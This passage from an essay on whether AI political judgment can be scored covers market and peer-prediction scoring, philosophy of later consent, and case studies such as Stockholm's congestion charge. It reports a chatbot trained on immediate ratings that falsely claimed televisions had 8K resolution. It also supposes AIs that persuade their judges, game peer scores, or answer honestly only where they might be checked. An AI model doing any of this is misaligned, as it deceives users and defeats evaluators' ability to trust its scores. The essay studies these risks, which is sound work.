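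Someone who knows something the other team doesn't has a reason to leave it out, as Dora did with her concern for the unborn. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. A 10% chance seems reasonable for an untranslated article. A new moral argument may be much harder to find, and if each person's chance is one in a thousand, all 50 will miss it 95% of the time.

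In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose extending reciprocal scoring to long-range scenarios, explanations and policy options, though they acknowledge that the gains may be limited to the next one to five years. In every case, the score measures agreement with other forecasters, who earned their reputations on factual questions.

### Markets that settle themselves

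Srinivasan and colleagues let a single group of forecasters settle its own question. Their self-resolving market works like this:

1. Forecasters take turns to state a probability, and each one sees all the earlier forecasts.
2. After each turn, the market has a small chance of ending, perhaps 2%.
3. When it ends, the organiser treats the last forecast as if it were the outcome.
4. Earlier forecasters earn money if they improved on the previous forecast and lose money if they made it worse.
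5. The last few receive a flat fee, because the final forecaster has not had enough new information since their turns.

If Ana raises the forecast from 50% to 60% and the last forecast is 70%, she earns 0.7 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.06. If the last forecast is 50%, she loses about 0.02. If everyone repeats the same number, they all earn zero because nobody improves on anyone else's forecast.

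The last forecaster's report can be used in place of the truth because she has seen what everyone else reported. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the forecasters share a prior, each has independent evidence about the answer, and enough of them come between any paid forecaster and the last. On political questions, many people get their opinions from the same party or newspaper. A hundred forecasts based on one editorial contain little more information than the first, but each forecaster might treat the earlier ones as independent evidence and become more confident.

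The method had not been tested on people when Srinivasan and colleagues proposed it. Lehmann classifies it as sequential peer prediction rather than a true market, and argues that an ordinary market settled by its own final price would be a bubble without fundamental value. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser could put trusted people at the end of the sequence. The residents' panel could take that role, but the earlier forecasters would then be predicting the panel's verdict, and somebody would have to pay for the panel.

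*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market by the evidence traders submit instead of by their forecasts. The main example is a market on which language model is better at a certain task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. Another language model checks the submissions, and traders can stake money to challenge its decisions. When enough evidence has arrived, a lottery picks the winning option, and options supported by more of the evidence have better odds.

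The lottery limits the influence of traders who withhold evidence. Suppose a market closes after 100 pieces of evidence, of which 70 favour model A and 30 favour model B. With one setting, A has a 98% chance of winning, but under the guarantee someone holding five pieces could still shift that chance by up to 25 percentage points. If the organiser makes the lottery ten times less sensitive, that limit falls to 2.5 points, but A's chance of winning falls to 60%. Even unanimous evidence would give A only a 73% chance. Hossain and colleagues reply that users can ignore the lottery and look at the evidence directly.

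This could be an improvement on counting opinions, since outsiders can inspect the evidence instead of trusting the traders. But whether a model answered a test question correctly is usually a matter of fact. In a market on whether a wealth tax is just, the evidence would be arguments, and somebody would have to decide which ones counted and which side each supported. If a language model decided, traders would profit by submitting arguments it was likely to accept. The market would then depend on agreement about what makes a good argument, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

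### Feedback after simulated consequences

Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give immediately after a conversation. The chatbot is then in the adviser's position, except that people rate it before seeing how its advice turns out, so it can earn higher ratings by making them too optimistic about the results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, reduce this incentive with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which simulates the consequences of the advice and shows them to the person before asking for a rating.

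They tested it mainly in an imaginary shop. The chatbot knew all the details of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask which products met it, then bought one or left. During training, another language model played the customer. It rated one chatbot straight after the conversation and another after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned steadily higher ratings while serving customers worse. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did.

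The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other, with these average results:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

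The benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. People were about equally happy with the two chatbots at first, so immediate ratings could not have shown which one was misleading them.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation does not have to be perfectly accurate. As long as its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome of a purchase by exaggerating. Simulation could make delayed endorsement much faster, because residents could judge the hospital plan after seeing a simulation of the next two years instead of living through them.

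But the shoppers had a fixed requirement, and the simulation only had to show whether a product met it. The residents would have to trust a simulation of queues, classrooms and taxes, and then decide which mattered most. The theory behind the method also assumes that people's preferences stay the same throughout. If the AI won support for the hospital by promising impossibly short queues, a good simulation would show that the promise was false. But if it persuaded residents to care less about schools, they would still approve after seeing the crowded classrooms.

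## Does later approval show that a judgment was right?

Scoring advice by later approval makes sense only if people judge a decision better afterwards than they could beforehand. Often they do, because they have seen the results. But a decision can change what people want, and even who is left to survey. People may then approve of it whether or not it was right.

### The case for hindsight

Parents make their children practise the piano, and many of the children are later glad of it. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin (1972) describes such parenting as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions. He calls this later approval "future-oriented consent". It limits parents' power because they have to consider what the child will come to welcome, not only what they want for the child.

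Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, uses consent to defend some coercion of adults for their own good. Her critic Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, lists the kinds of consent she accepts. People may agree beforehand or afterwards, or be disposed to agree afterwards if asked or told a relevant fact. On this view, a passer-by may drag a man off an unsafe bridge because the man will consent once he learns that it was about to collapse.

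The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that if the man instead condemns the rescue, any further interference would be wrong, but the original rescue was not, as long as the rescuer did not know that he would object. A decision can therefore be right even if the person it was meant to help never approves of it.

People can also learn about their own values in hindsight. In *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent*, White (2017) discusses Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens refuses to consider a relationship with a colleague because he thinks it improper for a butler. Years later she tells him that she has sometimes imagined a life with him, and his heart breaks. He had valued her more than he knew, so he could not have reported this in a survey at the time.

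Ideal-adviser theories take this reasoning furthest. They hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want for them. The philosopher Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a homesick traveller who craves milk but is dehydrated, so milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and that is why they are good for him. On such a theory, well-informed approval comes close to being what makes a decision right.

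### Glad whichever way it goes

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) accepts that this kind of reasoning often works. One evening she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work.

Her main example of how it can fail is about parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. If they refuse, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf man whose deafness has helped to shape his character and friendships. They will love him as he is and will not wish he had become someone else, so they can predict that they will be glad they refused. Harman argues that their gladness will be perfectly reasonable but is a bad reason to refuse, because it will come from love for a man they do not yet know.

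Harman also assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people reject. Another of her cases, which avoids that dispute, is a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has a baby now, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited, but she should still wait, because her life will go much better that way.

This challenges the idea that we should trust a better-informed later self now, as we would trust an expert. If a forecaster knew that better evidence would make her 90% sure of something tomorrow, it would be strange for her to be only 50% sure today. Beliefs are meant to be true, and the truth about a given event does not change, but what it is reasonable to prefer can change because people form new attachments.

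Harman argues that the girl can choose wrongly even though she will be glad whatever she does, because one of the choices is clearly worse. Picking the option that would make someone gladder would not help either. Harman gives the example of Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child so much that she could not bear to think of life without it. If she has no more children, she will be only mildly glad, because "prudence does not stir the same passion or intensity that love does".

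The best reply is that most political decisions are more like the choice between the paper and the film. Few residents will become attached to a hospital wing as parents do to a child. Harman herself thinks gladness is usually a good, though fallible, reason to believe that a choice was right. It is not a good reason when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. These exceptions matter more for policies that shape people's identities, such as which language schools teach in, than for bus timetables.

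Later approval can sometimes be useful evidence. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) argues that someone deciding whether to become a parent can reasonably rely on what parents say about the value of their lives. The basis for the parents' judgment matters, though. A mother who compares what she gained with what she gave up provides better evidence about the choice than one who says only that she cannot imagine life without her son, which shows her attachment to him.

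### Choosing for someone else

A government that adopts a policy is choosing for millions of people, many of whom opposed it. Howard (2015) asks in *Transforming Others* whether a prediction that "you'll be glad I did it" can justify a decision made for another person. She quotes a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who told French television viewers that his father had broken his legs when he was a child "so that I would walk comically, as a clown should". The old man was grateful, and his father could have predicted that, but it was still wrong to break the boy's legs.

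Howard also distinguishes between welcoming a result and endorsing the decision that led to it. Suppose a father gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be delighted with the money and still think the father should not have risked it. Similarly, residents might say they are happy with the new hospital without thinking the council had good reason to build it. A survey about advice therefore has to ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the council knew at the time.

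Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009) distinguishes being glad that something happened from consenting to it afterwards. A prankster throws your bag into a river, and you learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You may be glad that it happened and still demand payment for the bag. Chwang takes consenting afterwards to mean not minding what happened, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, so in this case you have not consented. People can also consent in this sense to things they never wanted.

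The clown's gratitude may also be an adaptive preference, which Howard, following Jon Elster, understands as one that people unconsciously adjust to fit the options they have left. A boy whose injuries rule out most other careers may persuade himself that clowning is the best one. His approval would then look exactly like resignation to a bad situation.

However, dismissing everyone who is content with a hard life would be insulting. Howard thinks the deaf baby's mother can reasonably deny that her deaf friends' contentment is adaptive. She can hold that deaf people can pursue the same range of worthwhile lives as hearing people, and that many of the obstacles they face come from how society treats them. The clown's father cannot say anything similar, because he broke his son's legs precisely to narrow the boy's choices. To apply this to a policy, we would ask whether the policy took away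 the options that people now say they do not want. For example, if a council closes every library and residents later say that they never cared for reading, their approval of the closures is suspect.

### When the decision produces the approval

John Rawls gave a more extreme case, in which a psychiatrist uses shock treatment to change a patient's philosophical beliefs. Afterwards the patient sincerely endorses both the new beliefs and the treatment. The psychiatrist justifies the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he treated her.

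Carter tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the interference not cause the later consent, for example by distorting the person's desires or withholding relevant information (Phipps-Morgan 2012, *Autonomy and Paternalism*). Applied too strictly, this requirement would exclude almost all later consent. Piano lessons, for example, make children appreciate music, which is partly why they are later glad of the lessons.

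The best reply, from Howard and Chwang, is that how a decision causes approval matters more than the fact that it does. Everyone's values have causes, but a patient who can give independent reasons for her new outlook is in a different position from one whose psychiatrist simply implanted it. Chwang objects to methods that bypass a person's reasoning. He points out that brainwashing someone into consenting beforehand would be just as bad as brainwashing them into approving afterwards, yet nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless.

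This reply is sound, but scoring political advice is still difficult. Good evidence, one-sided publicity and habit can all raise support for a hospital, and the approval rate does not show which of them did.

### Which later self has authority?

People change their minds more than once. White describes someone who stays late at work to finish an article. The decision looks wise when it leads to a prestigious fellowship, and foolish years later if it has weakened relationships the person cared about. Surveys at these two points would each give a clear answer, but the answers would conflict.

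Ideal-adviser theories seem to solve this by appealing to a self who knows everything relevant, including what each possible life would be like. But David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that such a self may not exist. For example, living in a closed religious community may feel the way it does partly because its members know no other life, so nobody could fully appreciate that life while remembering a dozen others. The adviser's preferences might also depend on the order in which she experienced the lives, or on the personality she brought to them, so two fully informed versions of the same person could give opposite advice.

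We can choose between selves in some reasonable ways. Chwang notes that a sober refusal yesterday may outweigh a drunken "yes" today. He cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg's proposal to give most weight to the decision a person made most voluntarily. We can also avoid the choice where the different selves agree. If residents approve of the hospital after a month, after two years and after a weekend of debate, it matters less which verdict has authority.

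When judgments made in different states of mind disagree, someone has to decide which state of mind is the most rational. Dworkin warns that disputes about what rational people would accept can be disguised disagreements about values. For example, a supporter of smaller classes could always say that residents who prefer the hospital have not thought hard enough about children.

### Would people have approved of the alternative?

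On Howard's solution, the prediction that someone will reasonably be glad of a decision can justify it if they would also reasonably have regretted the alternative. Harman would pass this test if she expected to regret going to the film. The deaf baby's parents would not, because their son would probably be glad either way. A decision also fails the test if the person would be unhappy either way. Howard's example is Milo, the boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out, so we can't tell from his regrets whether he should go.

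Applied to a council's choice between shorter hospital queues and smaller school classes, the test shows how little an approval rating can mean. Suppose the residents fall into three groups:

| Residents | Share | Approve of the hospital if the council builds it | Approve of smaller classes if the council chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever the council does | 40% | yes | yes |
| Approve only of the hospital | 30% | yes | no |
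| Approve only of smaller classes | 30% | no | yes |
| **Total approval** | | **70%** | **70%** |

Approval two years later would be 70% if the AI system recommended the hospital, and also 70% if it recommended smaller classes. Someone who had thought the two choices equally likely to be better should therefore still think so after seeing the result.

People who would approve of either option add equally to both totals, so any difference comes from those who would approve of only one. If 35% would approve of only the hospital, 15% of only smaller classes, 40% of either and 10% of neither, approval would be 75% for the hospital and 55% for smaller classes. The 20-point gap is more informative than either figure alone.

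Researchers cannot observe both outcomes in one town at the same time. They could randomly assign ten of 20 similar towns to build hospital wings and the other ten to hire teachers, or try each policy in turn in the same town. Asking residents to imagine the alternative is cheaper, but it requires them to predict feelings they have never had.

A difference in approval would not prove that one policy was better. Residents in both groups of towns would judge by values that the policies had helped form, which is why Howard warns against simply comparing how glad people would be. Mary, for example, would be gladder with a fifth child. Harman also leaves open whether people could reasonably regret a decision that really was best. The test is most useful for identifying approval that would have followed any decision.

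### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began a trial in which drivers paid to enter or leave the inner city at busy times. Few people had asked for it. According to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, the small Green party forced the trial through in exchange for supporting the national government, although Stockholm's mayor had promised not to introduce charges. Support fell during the preparations, then rose once the trial began.

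| When | Support |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | 36% of city residents |
| Last poll during the trial | 54% |
| Referendum after the trial | 52% or 53% |
| 2007 | 66% |
| 2013 | over 70% |

The first figure and the last two come from Corporate Knights, a Canadian magazine, and the poll during the trial comes from Access Magazine (2016). The two magazines give slightly different results for the referendum. The polls did not all cover the same area or ask the same question, so the table shows only the general trend.

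The simplest explanation is that people learned from experience, since congestion fell sharply and drivers could see it. *The Stockholm congestion charges*, a review of the first five years, attributes the strong public support to the measured and perceived effects on traffic and to people's general attitudes to the environment and politics. Eliasson and Jonsson (2011), in *The unexpected "yes"*, see the change as support for the theory that road pricing becomes more acceptable with familiarity.

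Familiarity might mean that people understand a policy better, or only that they have got used to it. Eliasson and Hamilton, working with Maria Börjesson, tried to separate these explanations by surveying Gothenburg residents before and after the city introduced a charge in January 2013. Support rose there too, but they concluded that the main reason was status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever is already in place, rather than any large change in what people believed about the charge. People with this bias resemble the 40% in the example who accept whatever the council does.

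Other factors also influenced public opinion. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* found that newspaper coverage became more positive at the same time as public opinion, mainly because positive articles replaced neutral ones. The coverage may have changed people's minds or reflected the change. In KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, Börjesson describes a feedback loop in which people who like the charge are more likely to believe that it works, and people who believe that it works are more likely to like it.

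People may not remember having disapproved. Eliasson (2014) estimated that more than half of the change in attitudes in Stockholm went unnoticed by the people whose attitudes changed. Researchers who want to know whether experience has changed people's opinions therefore need to record those opinions beforehand.

The referendum is better evidence than the later polls, even though the majority was smaller. The trial had ended before the vote, so voters had recently lived both with the charge and without it, and they could have refused to bring it back. By 2013 the charge had been back for six years, and some of the 70% may have approved only because they were used to it.

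*The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a review after ten years, reports that public support for the charges was increasing in Stockholm but declining in Gothenburg. An adviser who had recommended both schemes would have scored differently depending on the city and the year.

### Patients treated against their will

Psychiatric hospitals sometimes detain people who refuse treatment, and one common defence is that the patients will later be thankful. Priebe and colleagues tested this in two large studies. In *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (2009), they collected records on 1,570 patients in England. They interviewed about half of the patients in the first week, and about half of those again a year later. Of those interviewed again, 40% thought their admission had been justified.

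This figure is hard to interpret because only about a quarter of the original group answered the question after a year. The patients known to approve were about 10% of the total, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the missing patients disapproved, to about 85%, if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but patients who are angry about their treatment may well be less willing to discuss it with researchers, and those who have recovered may be too busy.

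The second study, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (2010), lost fewer patients to follow-up. Priebe and colleagues interviewed 2,326 patients in 11 European countries within a week of admission and reached 1,613 of them (69%) three months later. After one month, the share who thought the admission had been right ranged from 39% to 71% across countries. After three months, it ranged from 46% to 86%.

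Most patients in some countries therefore came to approve, which gives future-oriented consent some support. Some had probably been too ill at first to judge their situation. But a substantial minority still disapproved, so a doctor could not have told each patient "You'll thank me later" with much confidence. The studies also did not compare these patients with similar patients whom doctors had not detained, some of whom might have been just as glad to have avoided hospital.

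Philosophers discuss a version of the dropout problem too. Van De Veer objected that whether an intervention is permissible should not depend on luck, since lightning might strike the person before they could consent. Chwang replied that it may depend instead on whether it was reasonable to expect consent. That reply may excuse a doctor who acts in good faith, but it doesn't help a researcher, who needs people's actual answers to find out whether the expectation was reasonable.

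### Opinion after deliberation

Deliberative polls try to improve people's judgment before asking for it. In September 2019 the organisers of America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters, chosen to represent the country, to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. The voters read a briefing with arguments for and against a range of policies, discussed the policies in small moderated groups, and questioned experts. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys as the attendees but did not attend.

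In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) reported that some opinions changed a great deal. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving children government-funded savings bonds fell from 62% to 21%.

These voters had considered the alternatives, which someone who has simply got used to a policy may never do. But they had not lived with the policies, and the organisers had chosen the briefing and the experts. The voters also spent the weekend away from their usual newspapers and friends, and their opinions might have changed back once they returned home.

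A follow-up survey about a year later found lasting effects of a different kind. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues reported that participants differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted in 2020. They attributed this difference to greater political engagement. But people can stay engaged without keeping the policy opinions they formed over the weekend.

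If those opinions do fade, it is not obvious whether an adviser should be judged against them or against the later ones. A Republican who opposed deportation on Sunday and favoured it again by Christmas may have forgotten good arguments, or may no longer feel the social pressure of a friendly group. Ideal-adviser theories give priority to the better-informed view, but a change of opinion does not show which view that is.

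### When an AI shapes the judge

An AI system that advises a council may also talk to the residents who will later judge its advice. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversations with AI change people's political opinions. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

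Suppose 48% of residents would approve of the hospital on their own, and a conversation with the AI raises this to 58%. If about 40% of the effect remains after a month, approval will then be about 52%, still a majority. An assistant that residents use every day could renew the effect whenever it faded, although these experiments did not test that.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But a lasting change of opinion is not in itself a sign of manipulation. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a language model argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not weakened two months later. False claims and good evidence can both have lasting effects, so waiting a month or two before asking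 for a verdict does not remove the AI's influence.

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million ordinary conversations with the company's Claude models. They looked for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs about reality, their value judgments or their actions. In a typical example, a user asks whether a partner's behaviour is wrong, receives a definite moral verdict, and asks the model to write the message that ends the relationship. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common on personal subjects such as relationships.

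Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than others. But ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that users had acted on a distorted value judgment or sent a message that did not reflect their own values. Some of these users expressed regret, saying for example that they should have trusted their intuition. As with the shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues tested, people reacted more favourably at first than after seeing the consequences.

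One worrying exception was that users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to rate the conversations highly. They may have had no reason for regret, because they still believed what had misled them. The researchers could see only what users wrote to Claude, so they could not count people who regretted a conversation but never mentioned it. Still, we should expect this exception if approval depends on the judge's information. A resident who believes a false claim that the hospital has halved deaths from heart attacks will not become a better judge by believing it for two more years.

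### Making approval count for more

Approval is stronger evidence when people get their information from sources that the adviser does not control. Residents could get figures on queues and class sizes from an independent auditor, and a briefing that supporters of both plans have checked. The organisers could also choose some panel members at random and ask them not to discuss local politics with the AI. If 75% of the members who use it approve of the hospital and only 60% of the others do, the AI's conversations have probably raised approval by about 15 points. The comparison would not show whether the AI's arguments were good, but it would give reviewers a reason to check what the AI had told people.

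People also need a real chance to disapprove. Stockholm's voters had one, because a "no" could have kept the charge from returning. A patient still on a locked ward may worry that complaining will delay her release, so her approval means less. For the hospital decision, it would help to make the ballot secret and to hold it while the council could still change course. Once the wing is built and the money spent, residents may see little point in objecting.

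The panel should also judge the alternative. If a neighbouring town chose smaller classes, its residents could answer the same question about their own council's decision. One pair of towns is weak evidence because they will differ in other ways, but the comparison would at least show whether 70% approval is unusual. Asking panel members for their reasons would help separate those who compared the options from those who merely got used to the result.

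Finally, the organisers should draw the panel when the council makes its decision and keep track of everyone in it. A new hospital may attract nurses and older people to the suburb, while parents who wanted smaller classes move away. A sample of whoever lives there two years later would then favour the hospital even if nobody had changed their mind. If 90% of the original panel respond and 60% of them approve, approval across the whole panel must be between 54% and 64%. If only half respond, it could be from 30% to 80%.

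## Could any of these scores certify that an AI judges political questions better than people?

None of the scores described so far can certify an AI as a better judge than people, because each can reward something other than good judgment. To convince people who cannot assess the answers themselves, a score would have to meet four requirements:

- It rises when the AI's judgment improves.
- It does not rise merely because the AI agrees with people or persuades them.
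- It still works when the AI knows about the score and tries to raise it.
- Laypeople can understand why a high score is evidence of good judgment.

The last requirement is hard to meet because people are reluctant to defer to others on moral questions. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* points out that deferring to experts is normal in many fields but seems suspicious in morality. It explains this by comparing moral deference to deferring to a peer, someone no better placed than oneself to find the answer. If that is right, a certificate has to convince people that the AI is better placed than they are to answer moral questions, not only that it is well informed.

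### Five imagined AIs

Suppose the residents of Ana's suburb are looking for an AI to advise them on political questions, and they have five candidates:

- The better judge has noticed considerations that everyone else has missed, and it is right more often than anyone.
- The echo gives whichever answer most people give.
- The pollster forecasts opinion superbly but has no view of its own, so it gives whichever answer will score best.
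- The persuader changes people's minds, whether or not its own answers are right.
- The copies are many instances of one model, and they all make the same mistakes.

In the earlier wealth tax survey, either 40% or 10% of residents support the tax, and the two are equally likely. Under the Bayesian truth serum, an honest resident's information score averages about 0.06.

Suppose peer prediction is used to score a survey of many yes–no questions. On half of them 70% of residents say yes, and on the other half 30% do, so honest residents earn a multi-task score of 0.08, as before. The better judge agrees with the majority on four out of five questions and disagrees on the rest, where the majority says yes as often as no.

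The surprisingly popular rule picks answers, not judges, so its column shows when each AI would agree with its picks.

| AI | Bayesian truth serum | Peer prediction | Surprisingly popular rule | Later approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better judge | 0.42 or −0.83 for calling the tax just, depending on its neighbours | 0.12, because it rejects some majority answers | Agrees only where enough residents share its view | High if the people asked can see the benefits and care about them |
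| Echo | About −0.02, because the majority answer is not always surprisingly common | 0.20, because it matches the most peers | Agrees when the majority answer is also the surprisingly popular one | High until opinion changes |
| Pollster | 0.29, because it always picks the surprisingly common answer | 0.20, because it copies the echo | Always agrees | High, because it recommends what people will like |
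| Persuader | Rises if others do not notice the shift in opinion | Rises from 0.12 to 0.22 if it moves opinion ten points its way | Agrees more often if others do not notice the shift | Rises whether or not the advice was good |
| Copies | Rises if others underestimate how many copies there are | 0.50 when scored against one another | Their mistake can win if others underestimate how many copies there are | Low if the results expose the mistake, unless the copies also brief the residents |

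Like Dora, who counted people not yet born, the better judge gets no credit in the first three columns for what it alone has noticed. The proofs that honest answers score best do not prevent a system that merely repeats poll results from matching or beating it.

The pollster scores well in every column. In the wealth-tax survey, it scores 0.42 by saying yes when 40% support the tax and 0.16 by saying no when 10% do. Its average of 0.29 is almost five times an honest resident's score.

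Some anti-realists think justice is whatever people would endorse after proper reflection. They might accept an AI that could predict this endorsement as a good judge of what is just, but someone would still have to decide what counts as proper reflection.

In their talk, Qiu and colleagues considered rewarding models both for predicting others and for being hard to predict, since a better-informed reasoner should manage both. They saw that a model could exploit this by predicting others honestly and answering the question itself at random.

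Later approval is the only score that can credit a better judge for seeing something its peers missed, because people may come to see it too once they have the results. It also marks down an AI that only echoes current opinion, which would have advised Stockholm against its congestion charge when only 36% of residents were in favour. But an AI that persuades people to approve of its advice, or one that predicts what they will later approve of, can score as well as the better judge. Comparing a decision's approval with what the alternative would have received removes approval that any decision would have received, but not approval won by persuasion.

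### Testing a score where answers are known

A more promising argument is that, although nobody can check value judgments directly, researchers could test a score on questions with known answers. If it ranked judges correctly there, they would trust it on questions without known answers. Similarly, people trust new doctors after examiners have tested them on cases with an established diagnosis.

Some evidence supports the argument. EigenBench's ranking of models on science questions closely matched their real test results. Qiu and colleagues also found that the further one model led another in peer scores on a subject, the further it tended to lead in accuracy.

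Extending a score from facts to values, however, requires several assumptions:

- Value questions have correct answers, or something close enough to them.
- The abilities that produce correct factual answers also produce good value judgments.
- Agreement among peers is as good a sign of truth about values as it is about facts.
- The AI answers both kinds of question in the same way.

The second is doubtful because, as Williams argues, experts who agree on the facts still differ in their values. The fourth fails if the AI is trying to pass. The AI can easily tell a chemistry question from a question about justice, so it could answer chemistry questions honestly because someone may check the answers, but tell people what they want to hear about justice.

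A score that works in one factual subject can fail in another. Qiu and colleagues' scores worked in mathematics but were almost useless in the humanities and misleading on general knowledge. This was not a direct test of political judgment, and the scores might do better on an argument about a wealth tax, which involves plenty of reasoning, than on dates and names. But the result shows that researchers need to validate a score again in each new field, and they cannot do that for values.

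Validation also tends to use the easiest questions. In *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, Williams (2026) applies his circle to AI systems that screen out misinformation. Developers might test such a system against scientific facts that are unlikely to change, such as that the Sun is a star. Williams argues that experts are most likely to have settled the easy questions, so success on these facts is poor evidence that the system judges disputed questions well.

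*AllotNet* (2026) describes a model of how people think humanitarian aid should be allocated. Because "on real preference data there is no answer key", its designers simulated a population with hidden moral types and deliberate biases, then scored the model on whether it could recover them. This is a sensible test of whether a model can detect what people value, but it cannot show whether those values are good, because the designers chose them.

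*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports that AI detects moral content in text better than human annotators. To check this, an independent expert reviewed posts in which the AI had found much more moral content than the annotators, and agreed with the AI in most cases. Detecting moral content is much closer to a factual task than deciding what is just, but the evidence that AI did it better still came from a person's judgment. Because of how the posts were selected, the review could catch the annotators' omissions but not the AI's.

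### Comparing models with economists

An AI's opinions on policy can at least be compared with those of experts. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, put 885 propositions to 15 language models. A panel of leading academic economists had already given 45,983 responses to the same propositions in polls since 2011. The models chose from five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and an answer counted as a match if it was the economists' most common one.

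The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, matched the economists 65% of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, 45%. These figures understate how often the models and economists agreed on the direction of an answer, because the economists chose "strongly agree" 13% of the time and the models almost never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the economists exactly on 59% of propositions but came within one step on 97%.

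Gürdal and Torul found that the models did worse on propositions from after 2019, mainly because the economists themselves were more divided or uncertain about them. The models' confidence ratings stayed too high, averaging 7.5 out of 10 compared with 5.8 for the economists. Grok 4.1 had the lowest match rate but very high confidence.

Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that matching the dominant view is not the same as being correct. If an AI understood economics better than the panel, it would lose a point every time it corrected the panel's mistakes. The comparison can therefore show that an AI judges as well as economists do, but not that it judges better. It is also least informative on questions that divide economists, where a better judge would be most useful.

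### Testing the reasoning

Matching verdicts can also hide differences in reasoning. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) finds that models can agree closely with human majorities while appealing to different moral grounds, so their answers might differ in new cases. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the related "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments.

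*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) therefore assesses five parts of moral reasoning instead of the verdict alone: whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, connects them to moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgment, and notices when it needs more information.

This approach could reward the better judge. If that judge points out that a policy will harm people not yet born, others can see that this matters even if they had not thought of it. Laypeople can also follow such an assessment more easily than a truth-serum score. But an examiner has to decide which features matter and how much. The philosopher Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. A libertarian examiner might mark down an answer on the wealth tax that ignored property rights, while a utilitarian might mark down one that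 treated them as important in themselves.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that doesn't use human answers as a standard. Researchers altered cases in morally irrelevant ways and compared the features that eight models picked out. The number of features changed significantly, but their meaning stayed much the same. This test of stability is useful because a model that failed it badly would be a poor judge, but a model with consistently bad values could still pass.

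### Asking people which value is wiser

The "moral graph" comes closer to ranking value judgments themselves. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, recruited 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. The process then worked like this:

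1. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. It summarised the answer as a value, described by what someone who held it would pay attention to.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's.
3. Participants read three stories each and said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
4. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.

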